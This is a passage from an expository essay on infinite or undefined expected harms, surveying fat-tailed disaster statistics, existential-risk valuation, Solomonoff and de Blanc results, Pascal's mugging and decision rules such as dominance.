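The higher cap is more than a million times the lower one. With an exponent of 1, every tenfold increase in the cap adds only 2.3 expected deaths, so even a very rough guess at M is enough. When the exponent α is below 1, multiplying a large cap by c multiplies the expected harm by roughly c^(1−α). At an exponent of 0.5, the median disaster kills four people, but half of the 179,000 expected deaths come from the one-in-89,000 chance that all 8 billion people die.

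With such a tail, even the method of capping matters. An analyst who discards outcomes above 8 billion and rescales the remaining probabilities, instead of counting those outcomes as 8 billion, gets 89,000 expected deaths for an exponent of 0.5. For an exponent of 1, switching methods lowers expected deaths only from 24 to 23.

### An upper limit on warming

Costello, Neubert, Polasky and Solow (2010) argued in *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* that willingness to pay becomes infinite in Weitzman's model because warming has no upper limit. They argued that a distribution with a ceiling on warming makes willingness to pay finite.

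How much a limit on warming helps depends on the damage formula. The figures here again use Weitzman's Pareto distribution for warming, with η = 2 and any warming above the limit counted as equal to the limit. Under the DICE formula, warming raises the expected value of 1/C by about 4% with a limit of 25°C, a limit of 100°C or no limit. Under Weitzman's exponential formula, the rise is 4% with a limit of 25°C and 11% with a limit of 50°C, but with a limit of 100°C the expected value of 1/C is about 380,000 times its value without warming.

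The tail of temperature is the same in both calculations, but exponential damages turn it into a far heavier tail of harm, and the tail of harm determines how much the ceiling matters. A limit of 100°C is therefore no practical help with the exponential formula, although it makes the expected harm finite.

### The shadow mean of wars and pandemics

Deaths have a more obvious ceiling than warming, since no war or disease can kill more people than are alive. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb developed a method for estimating the mean when harm has such a ceiling but the recorded events look like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean.

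The difficulty is that no recorded event comes near the ceiling. An ordinary power law therefore fits the data well but gives positive probability to impossible death tolls. The sample average is finite but unreliable, because the rare events that contribute most to the true mean may be missing from the record. Cirillo and Taleb first stretch the data so that the ceiling moves to infinity. If L is the smallest event considered and H is the world population, a death toll y becomes

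z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

For small y this changes almost nothing. With H at 7.7 billion, the 137.5 million deaths of the Black Death become 138.7 million. A disease that killed half the world would move from 3.85 billion to about 5.3 billion, and one that killed everybody would move to infinity. Taleb and Cirillo then fit a power-law tail to the stretched data, where an unbounded tail is legitimate, and convert the fitted distribution back to the original scale. The mean on that scale is finite, and they call it the *shadow mean* because it is not visible in the data. They write in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) that this conversion differs from simply cutting the distribution off mainly because it is smooth.

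*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies the method to 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015. It scales each death toll to the world population of 2015, so the 13 million deaths attributed to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China count as about 390 million. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the tail exponent is about 0.63. The sample mean is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. A later version, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), estimates that the true mean is at least three times the sample mean.

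Raising the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion people increased the shadow mean by about 9%, to 40.4 million. The capped power law gives nearly the same increase, since 1.25^0.37 is 1.09. The method is therefore stable for any plausible estimate of the world's population, but only because that population is well known. With an exponent of 0.63, a ceiling uncertain by a factor of a million would leave the mean uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

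There is less evidence on pandemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, used 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. About a third of them killed more than 200,000, and for these the sample mean was 13.9 million deaths and the shadow mean 20.1 million. Using the shadow mean for these larger epidemics raised the mean across all 72 from 4.9 million to 7 million.

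The estimated tail exponent was again about 0.62, but one standard error either way gives a range of 0.47 to 0.91. A tenfold increase in the ceiling would multiply the mean by 3.4 at the lower value but by only 1.2 at the higher one. Cirillo and Taleb changed each death toll at random by up to 20% and always found an exponent below 1. That test covers errors in the historical records, but not the chance that a different sample of 72 epidemics would have produced a different tail. They concede in a footnote that more data on large epidemics could make the estimated mean finite even without a ceiling.

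### A rival fit to the same epidemics

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, argued that the pandemic data do not establish a power law. He fitted a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll is normally distributed. Its tail is heavy but eventually falls faster than any power, so its mean is finite. Random samples of 72 events from this distribution reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean.

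Corral tested the two distributions against each other and found the power law adequate for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once he included smaller ones. The estimated exponent also kept rising as he restricted the data to larger events, which would happen with a log-normal but not with a true power law.

The criticism removes the infinity, but the ceiling still has a large effect. Corral's fitted log-normal has a mean of about 25 million deaths, five times the sample mean, and more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill over 7.7 billion people. Capping deaths at the world population lowers the mean to about 14 million. So a finite mean can also depend on impossible events, although the ceiling changes this one by a factor of less than two, while the power law's mean is infinite without a ceiling.

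*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) concludes from the power-law result that forecasters should predict something other than the mean, which is so far into the tail that it is almost never observed. The same advice would apply to Corral's log-normal, whose median is far below its mean.

### Whose lives count towards the ceiling?

World population is the right ceiling only if the harm of a disaster consists of the deaths of people now alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction also prevents all the lives that would have followed.

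Counting those lives raises M in the capped power law and also makes the harm jump when the last survivor dies. Suppose the death toll still stops at 8 billion, but killing everyone also prevents 10¹⁶ future lives. With a tail exponent of 1, the chance of killing everyone is one in 8 billion, and the future lives add 1.25 million to the expected harm of 24. With an exponent of 0.5, they add about 110 billion. The reassuring result for an exponent of 1 holds only if harm grows smoothly up to the ceiling.

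If a billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives in total. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that, on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

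Bostrom estimates that 10⁵² lives are possible if future people settle other stars and live as computer simulations. He gives this estimate a 1% chance of being correct and values a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. In the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a user could not make sense of the arithmetic. The user's confusion was justified, because multiplying 10⁵² by 1% and by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times Bostrom's figure. His conclusion is the same with either figure, which shows how little it depends on the exact inputs when the ceiling is this high.

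The height of the ceiling depends partly on ethics. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead holds that it matters that people exist in the future, that further periods of flourishing do not have diminishing value, and that future benefits should not be discounted. Together these views give a very high ceiling. Other views lower it sharply. Discounting at a constant 0.1% a year limits the value of an endless future with a steady population to that of 1,000 present years. On a *person-affecting* view, under which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, lives that never begin are no loss. The ceiling is then close to the present population, though *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that extinction might harm existing people in ways beyond the years of life they lose.

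### Tarsney on later disruptions

A large potential future need not have a large expected value, because something else may destroy it later. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney included this possibility in a model of a $1 million grant to reduce the risk of extinction in the next thousand years.

The model has a constant annual rate r of events that cancel the grant's effect. Humanity might survive the thousand years and then die out anyway, or it might die out and another intelligent species might take its place. The rate r therefore discounts the years after the first thousand, just as a known hazard rate discounts a promised reward.

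Tarsney considers two futures. In one, humanity stays on Earth, which remains habitable for 500 million years, and people live a total of 6 billion healthy years of life annually. In the other, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star, and the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Dividing his results by the grant's effect on the chance of survival gives the expected loss from extinction in healthy years of life.

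| Annual rate r | Expected cost if people stay on Earth | Expected cost if they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 6 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁹ |

To estimate how much $1 million would reduce extinction risk, Tarsney assumes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. That sum pays for two trillionths of the labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he means as a very cautious lower bound. He estimates that spending the money on public health instead would gain 10,000 healthy years. Reducing extinction risk then does better only if r is below about 0.0135% a year with space settlement, or about one in 80 million a year without it.

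Nobody knows r, and averaging over its possible values changes the result. Tarsney gives space settlement a probability of one in a thousand. If settlement happens, he gives a one-in-a-thousand probability that r is one in a million a year or lower. The probability of both is one in a million. If both hold, the grant is worth 47 million times as much as the health programme, so this case adds 47 times the programme's value to the grant's expected value. The remaining cases, in which he puts r at 0.1% a year, add almost nothing.

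He then adds small probabilities of faster travel and of simulated minds, with 10²⁵ lives around each star. Together, these assumptions have a probability of one in 10¹⁴ and raise the expected value of the grant to at least 160 billion times that of the health programme. An anonymous reviewer told him that the probabilities of the two additions might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney thinks such low estimates are overconfident but admits that these judgements are partly subjective. He is also uneasy about basing the choice on such small probabilities, which is an objection to the decision rule rather than the calculation.

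### Thorstad on continuing risk

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, reached a more modest valuation by starting from the high risks that many advocates of extinction prevention believe in. His basic model, which he credits to Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

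v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century this is four centuries' worth, and at 0.1% it is nearly a thousand.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk r by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later centuries, a total of v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, whatever the value of r. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When r is higher, the action adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

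More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If a century's value is proportional to its place in the sequence, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of the present century's value when r is 20%, and 50 times that value when r is 0.2%. Another optimistic assumption is that an action cuts the risk by 10% in every century for ever. At a starting risk of 20%, that action would be worth only five ninths of the present century's value.

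Thorstad finds that one assumption, the *time of perils* hypothesis, restores a very large value to reducing risk. The hypothesis is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving that long. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will reduce risk far enough and soon enough. Much of the risk comes from new technology, and he sees no strong reason to expect future technology to be less dangerous.

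Thorstad's paper leaves out the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single actor that could manage the other risks. In replies to Harris's summary of the paper, one reader called this omission very unsatisfactory, because AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another answered that the idea is unproven and that one paper need not settle everything. The omission does not affect the paper's conditional result, but it weakens the inference that the hypothesis is improbable because these arguments for it fail.

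### Averaging over the continuing risk

Let this century's risk be 20% and the risk in every later century be s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f × 0.2 × v/s, so its expected value depends on the mean of 1/s. Even someone who finds the time of perils improbable has to give it some weight, and a small weight on very low values of s can make that mean large.

If s is certainly 20%, a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century. If we instead give a 1% weight to s being one in a million, the mean of 1/s rises from 5 to about 10,000, and the cut is worth 200 centuries. With a weight of one in 10,000, it is worth about two centuries, or 20 times the original figure. Thorstad's low valuation therefore depends on near-certainty that the later risk will stay high, which is a much stronger claim than saying it probably will.

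Uncertainty does not always have this effect. If the unknown risk r is the same in this century as in all later ones, a proportional cut is worth fv whatever r is, so its expected value is also fv. This is because the future is likely to be long only if r is low, and then there is little present risk to remove. The large expectation returns only if today's risk could be high while later risk is low, or if, as in Tarsney's model, the action changes the chance of survival by a fixed amount however safe the future is.

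If s could be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected length of the future can be infinite, as with the uncertain hazard rates discussed earlier. A physical limit on how long humanity can last makes the expectation finite. Tarsney's two limits are 500 million years on Earth and 10¹⁴ years until the last stars burn out. The table gives the expected length of the future, including this century, if humanity survives this century, for two priors on s between 0 and 1.

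| Longest possible future | Uniform prior on s | Density proportional to 1/√s |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million years | 16 centuries | 4,000 centuries |
| 10¹⁴ years | 28 centuries | 1.8 million centuries |

The two priors give capped power laws, with a tail exponent of 1 for the uniform prior and 0.5 for the other. Under the uniform prior, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth is worth between a third and about half of a century with either limit. Under the other prior, it is worth about 80 centuries with the shorter limit and 35,000 with the longer one.

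## What happens when the hypotheses include every computable world?

The priors considered so far each assume a particular kind of world and leave only one or two quantities unknown, such as a hazard rate or the spread of future consumption. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Theorists often treat it as an ideal of open-minded inference, but it gives a finite expected harm only if the harm has an upper limit or no program can compute the harm.

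### Solomonoff's universal prior

Suppose all observations arrive as a string of 0s and 1s. Each hypothesis is a program that prints the string seen so far and then continues it. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To predict the next symbol, one compares the total weight of the programs that print a 0 next with the total weight of those that print a 1.

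*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes this prior as combining two old principles. Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. Short programs supply most of the weight, and the length of the shortest program that produces something is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

The prior's main attraction is that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the observations come from any computable probability distribution. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors in predicting a binary sequence, summed over an infinite future, are at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the true distribution in bits, plus a constant. But computers can't calculate the prior exactly and can only approach its weights from below.

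Marcus Hutter built the same prior into AIXI, a model of a general agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent gives every program that could be its environment a weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length. It discards the programs that contradict its history and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter kept this total finite by limiting the reward in each cycle and either stopping the count at a horizon or discounting later rewards.

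Dropping the horizon causes problems even when the agent knows the environment. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday. If its lifetime is fixed, it works first and rests afterwards, but if its lifetime is unlimited, it can always do better by working one more day before resting, so it never rests and its total reward is zero.

### Weights that sum to less than one

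After printing the string seen so far, some programs stop, and others run forever without printing anything more. If programs with 40% of the weight print a 0 next, programs with 50% print a 1, and the remaining 10% print nothing, the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to only 90%. A prior with this property is called a *semimeasure*.

Rescaling can turn a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution, but it can't do this for an improper prior, whose total weight is infinite. For example, dividing weights of 40% and 50% by their sum, 0.9, gives about 44% and 56%. After rescaling, however, a computer can no longer approximate the weights steadily from below.

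The infinite expectations arise because the universal prior's weights fall so slowly as the harm grows. Missing weight cannot cause them if it contributes nothing to the expectation. Suppose hypothesis n is that 2ⁿ people will die. A program for this hypothesis has to specify n, which takes about log₂n + 2 log₂(log₂n) bits plus a constant, by a standard bound that Hutter gives. For n = 1,000, that is about 17 bits, leaving the constant aside. The weight is then about one in 100,000, while the harm is about 10³⁰¹ deaths.

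In this example, the chance of exceeding x deaths falls more slowly than any power of x, so the tail exponent is zero. Doubling a high ceiling on deaths would therefore roughly double the expected harm.

### De Blanc's proof

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that using weights that fall faster or a utility function that rises more slowly does not fix this as long as the weights and the utility function are both computable.

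In de Blanc's model, the environment answers every whole number with a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the answers so far. De Blanc requires that a program can compute a positive lower bound on each hypothesis program's weight from its position in a numbered list. The utility of an answer must be unbounded in absolute value, and a program must be able to compute a lower bound on that absolute value that is also unbounded.

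The proof has four steps.

1. Let B(n) be the largest answer that any of the first n programs gives to input k, ignoring programs that never answer. De Blanc compares these values to the *busy beaver* numbers, which describe the most that programs of a given size can do before stopping.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it did not, some computable function F would always be larger than B. But one can write a program that finds its own position m in the list and answers F(m), because a theorem by Stephen Kleene allows programs to refer to themselves. That program is among the first m, so B(m) is at least F(m), which is a contradiction.
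3. For each program that produces one of these record answers, one can build a hypothesis that agrees with all the data and gives input k a utility of at least B(n) in absolute size. The new hypothesis's position in the list is computable from the old program's, so one divided by its weight is at most some computable function q(n).
4. By step 2, B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often. Each time, utility multiplied by weight is at least 1 in absolute size. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot settle on a finite value.

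If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore infinite. A bounded utility function always has a finite expectation, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

The result covers far more than Solomonoff's weights. A prior that gives an n-bit program a weight of 2 to the power −2ⁿ still has a computable lower bound, and a utility equal to the logarithm of the logarithm of the death toll is still computable and unbounded. Collecting more data does not change the result, because the hypotheses in step 3 are constructed to fit all the data.

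### From single answers to policies

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes in repeated cycles. A *policy* specifies an action for every possible history, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations. Suppose utility has no upper limit and, for any level, a program can confirm from some finite run of observations that utility exceeds that level. Then the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility has no lower limit in the same sense, the expectation is −∞ or undefined. If it has neither limit, the expectation is undefined.

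The worlds in this proof deliver their enormous utility whatever the agent does, so they may cancel when the agent compares two policies. A small change to the programs gives some worlds that deliver the utility only after one particular action, and others that deliver it only after the alternative. With these worlds included, the difference in expected utility between two policies is also undefined if they differ in their next action.

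De Blanc suggests four ways out:

- **Let utility depend on the world and not on observations.** People care about their families, not just about seeing them. The theorem then does not apply, though de Blanc thinks a similar argument might.
- **Use a utility function that no program can compute.** His example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the observations, which is unbounded but, he says, has a finite expectation.
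- **Leave out some computable worlds.**
- **Use a bounded utility function.** De Blanc thinks this may be the simplest solution.

Whether the second suggestion works depends on the prior. It works for de Blanc's illustrative prior, which halves the weight with each step down the numbered list, but fails for Solomonoff's, which halves the weight only with each extra bit. Some worlds display a whole number and then nothing else. Among these, the numbers with k binary digits have a total weight of at least a constant times 1/k², and most of them have a complexity of about k. Each k therefore adds at least a constant times 1/k to the average complexity, so the total diverges like the harmonic series.

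### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) presents the problem as a street robbery. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger still, but a very short program can compute it.

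If the stranger's story takes a million bits to describe, its weight is about 10^(−301,030). A tower of four threes, 3^(3^(3^3)), has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by this weight removes only about 301,000 of them. The number in the threat is far larger, so the reduction is proportionally even smaller.

An obvious reply is that the stranger might equally well kill the people after getting the money. Yudkowsky answered that the two probabilities would have to cancel exactly. If they differ by even one part in 10^(301,030), the difference outweighs everything else at stake. A commenter on his post argued that we should expect a difference because people keep their word more often than chance would dictate.

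Yudkowsky was mainly worried about machines. Most people would dismiss the threat, but an AI that literally followed an approximation of Solomonoff's method could let the threat override all its other aims. He considered penalizing hypotheses that need a great deal of computation, and saw that this would remove the problem. But the penalty would also imply that distant galaxies are probably lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computation.

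Nick Bostrom retold the story in a philosophy journal in 2009. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) recounts his dialogue, in which Pascal gives up his wallet for a tiny chance of 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days of happy life. Any hypothesis that takes 60 bits or more to describe has a weight below 10⁻¹⁸, so Pascal could refuse this offer while keeping both Solomonoff's prior and unbounded utility, but he could not refuse an offer of 3↑↑↑↑3 days on the same grounds.

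*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. The stakes are finite, as in Tarsney's model, so the expectation is finite.

### Hanson's penalty on influence

According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different prior in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Under his *leverage penalty*, the probability that one person can affect N others is inversely proportional to N. If one person decides the fate of N people, someone picked at random from the N has only a one-in-N chance of being the one who decides.

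The penalty makes the expected number of people affected finite. A hypothesis with weight w before the penalty has weight at most w/N afterwards, so it adds at most w to the expectation. The original weights sum to at most one, so the expectation cannot exceed one. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because weights that shrink this fast have no computable lower bound.

The drawback is that evidence may never overcome the low starting probability. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* restates Yudkowsky's objection that someone who starts by giving a claim a probability of one in a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) needs about a googol bits of evidence to take it seriously. No human being could take in that much evidence. Anyone whose actions might affect whether a googolplex of descendants ever live would therefore still disbelieve a well-tested physical theory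 that allowed for them.

The penalty is much less severe for smaller stakes. If 10¹⁶ future lives depend on one decision, the prior falls by a factor of 10¹⁶. About 53 bits of evidence can make up for that, which is as much information as the exact result of 53 coin tosses.

The penalty also makes some actions hard to explain. Suppose a mugger threatens N people, and the prior probability that he is telling the truth is 1/N. He then does something that is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. If N is far larger than a billion, the probability rises to about a billion divided by N, so paying him saves about a billion lives in expectation, however large N is. The victim should therefore pay, despite being almost certain that paying will achieve nothing.

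The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that such muggers are lying or mistaken, but concedes that penalizing large utilities in the prior would still allow some long-shot gambles. The leverage penalty also leaves large worlds possible. One comment on Christiano's work on unbounded utility points out that if one person's decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, a world could also contain 3↑↑↑3 people making ordinary decisions in parallel. Together, those decisions would have just as much at stake, although nobody would have unusual influence.

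### Christiano's impossibility results

De Blanc's theorems assume a particular kind of prior and calculate expectations. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, assumed neither. He started from preferences between *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and showed that three conditions cannot all hold:

- **Antisymmetry.** Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
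- **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. In other words, a half chance of the next outcome, with a poor baseline outcome otherwise, is better than having the current one for certain.
- **Dominance.** If every lottery in a mixture is replaced by a better one, the mixture improves, even if it has infinitely many components.

For example, suppose a lottery has prizes worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Suppose we replace the 0 with a coin toss between 0 and 1, and every other prize with a coin toss between 0 and the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better. But its chance of 0 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, its chance of 1 is 1/4, its chance of 3 is 1/8, and so on. The new lottery is the same as the original, so the original is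 better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

The second result needs only a weaker form of dominance, which compares each component with one fixed outcome. It assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Consider a lottery with values of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The probability-weighted values are +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If we group these terms in pairs from the start, every pair has a negative sum, so the lottery is worse than getting nothing. But if we leave the first term alone and pair the rest, every group has a positive sum, so the lottery is better than getting nothing.

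Christiano's third result replaces dominance with a principle he finds harder to reject. If someone is indifferent between an outcome and each lottery in a set, they should be indifferent between that outcome and any mixture of those lotteries. Consider a lottery with values of +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on, and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Its terms contribute +0.5 and −0.5 alternately. Pairing the terms from the start cancels everything, which makes the lottery exactly as good as nothing. But starting the pairing at the second term leaves the first +0.5, which makes the same lottery strictly better than nothing. The proof also uses two milder conditions, that preferences are transitive and that an even mixture of two lotteries ranks between them.

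Christiano considers bounded utility the easiest way to avoid the problem, but he notes that unbounded utility describes what someone wants, and it is not clear that a proof gives them a reason to stop wanting it. For people committed to utilities unbounded in both directions, he thought the most appealing option was to give up representing uncertainty with probabilities. He later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

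Several commenters on the post objected to the infinite mixtures. One can allow unbounded utilities without contradiction by admitting only lotteries whose extreme outcomes are unlikely enough to keep expectations finite, and any finite mixture of these lotteries is also admissible. This works if one can choose which lotteries to consider, but Solomonoff's universal prior already includes lotteries that this rule excludes. One commenter noted that a short program can pick a target utility from a St Petersburg distribution and then search for an outcome that reaches it. The prior gives that program positive weight, so the overall expectation is also infinite.

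### What the missing weight is worth

The universal prior's missing weight matters once an agent can have goals other than collecting rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two interpretations of this weight. Under the first, the agent dies when a program stops producing observations, so its utility function must assign values to histories that end. Under the second, the program has only failed to make a prediction, and the missing weight represents complete ignorance about what comes next.

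Under the second interpretation, the semimeasure represents the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as it does. If utility is bounded, the *Choquet integral* gives the lowest expected utility among these distributions. In effect, it assigns all the missing weight to the worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is a future without rewards, so both interpretations give the same value.

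In other cases the choice of interpretation can change the decision. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If an ending is interpreted as death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, and the agent should choose action 1. If an ending is interpreted as ignorance and no reward can be below 1, the agent counts 1 for every missing step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should choose it.

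Wyeth and Hutter also need utility to be *continuous*, meaning that observations far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference to it. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for acting at time t, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. Their model allows only finitely many actions and observations at each step, which makes any continuous utility function bounded, so De Blanc's infinities cannot occur.

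The two interpretations can give very different estimates of harm. Suppose programs with 99% of the weight predict no deaths and the other 1% predict nothing. If an ending means that no further harm occurs, the expected number of deaths is zero. Rescaling the 99% to 100% also gives zero. The worst-case calculation gives 80 million deaths with a ceiling of 8 billion, and infinity without a ceiling, even though every program that makes a prediction predicts no deaths. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing weight corresponds to a chance of death, but they say that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

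## How can one choose when expected harms are infinite or undefined?

Suppose a government has to choose between two vaccines. The side effects of one will kill 10 people, and those of the other will kill 10,000. Each vaccine also carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of a St Petersburg harm, which kills 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on. That tiny chance makes the expected harm of both vaccines infinite, so anyone who compares only expected harm has to treat them as equally bad.

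An option with no chance of such a harm would be better than both, because its expected harm would be finite. But if harm is unbounded and the prior resembles Solomonoff's, every option carries some chance of such a harm. If benefits are unbounded too, the expectations are undefined and cannot be compared even with a finite one.

### The Pasadena game

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a gamble with an undefined expectation in *Vexing expectations* (2004). In their *Pasadena game*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, which is a reward when n is odd and a penalty when n is even. The payoffs are therefore +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on. Multiplying each by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

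1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms sum to ln 2, or about 0.69. But the order in which the outcomes are listed is arbitrary, and other orders can give different totals.

| Order in which the terms are added | Total |
|---|---|
| One reward, then one penalty | 0.69 |
| Two rewards, then one penalty | 1.04 |
| One reward, then four penalties | 0 |
| One reward, then sixteen penalties | −0.69 |

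Every row uses every term exactly once. Since the rewards alone sum to infinity and so do the penalties, reordering the terms can produce any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek rejected the reply that one order is privileged.

The philosopher Mark Colyvan replied that the choice whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. In *Perplexing expectations* (2006), Hájek and Nover defended it as a genuine decision problem, in which every probability and payoff is well defined. They attributed the difficulty to the standard axioms of preference, which leave the game's value open. In *Complex Expectations*, they discuss a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite value for the game is consistent with those axioms. The same is true of the Altadena game, which pays one unit more than the Pasadena game after every sequence of tosses. Someone could therefore obey the axioms and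 still prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game.

Even a small chance of a Pasadena game is enough to leave a choice without an expected value. Suppose a policy will save 1,000 lives but has a one-in-a-billion chance of also starting a Pasadena game whose payoffs are lives. The policy's benefits and harms, weighted by their probabilities, each sum to infinity, so its expected value is undefined. If doing nothing carries the same small chance, its expected value is undefined too. Comparing expected values then provides no reason to save the 1,000 lives.

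One could try to avoid infinite or undefined expected harms by giving the game a probability of exactly zero. In *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, Hájek and Smithson (2012) observed that the need to act seems to require this, even though open-mindedness seems to forbid it. They proposed an indeterminate probability with a lower limit of zero, which allows a decision, and an upper limit above zero, which keeps the possibility open. But the decision still relies on the zero end of the range, so in practice the person chooses as if the game were impossible.

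### Comparing two policies directly

Policy A leads to a St Petersburg harm. Policy B leads to the same harm if a separate fair coin lands heads, and to no harm if it lands tails. Both policies have infinite expected harm, yet B is clearly better. If that coin lands heads, the same number of people die under either policy. If it lands tails, nobody dies under B and at least two people die under A.

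This argument uses *dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good however the uncertain events turn out, and better in at least one case. Colyvan recommended dominance reasoning in 2006 for cases where expectations fail. Dominance reasoning is safe but often gives no ranking. If B also causes one death for certain, it is worse than A by one death when the coin lands heads, so neither policy dominates.

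*Stochastic dominance* covers more cases because it doesn't depend on which event leads to which outcome. One policy stochastically dominates another if, for every number x, it is no more likely to kill at least x people, and for some x it is less likely. B with one certain death stochastically dominates A. For example, its chance of killing at least four people is 25%, compared with 50% for A. B still dominates A with two certain deaths, but not with three, because A might kill only two people.

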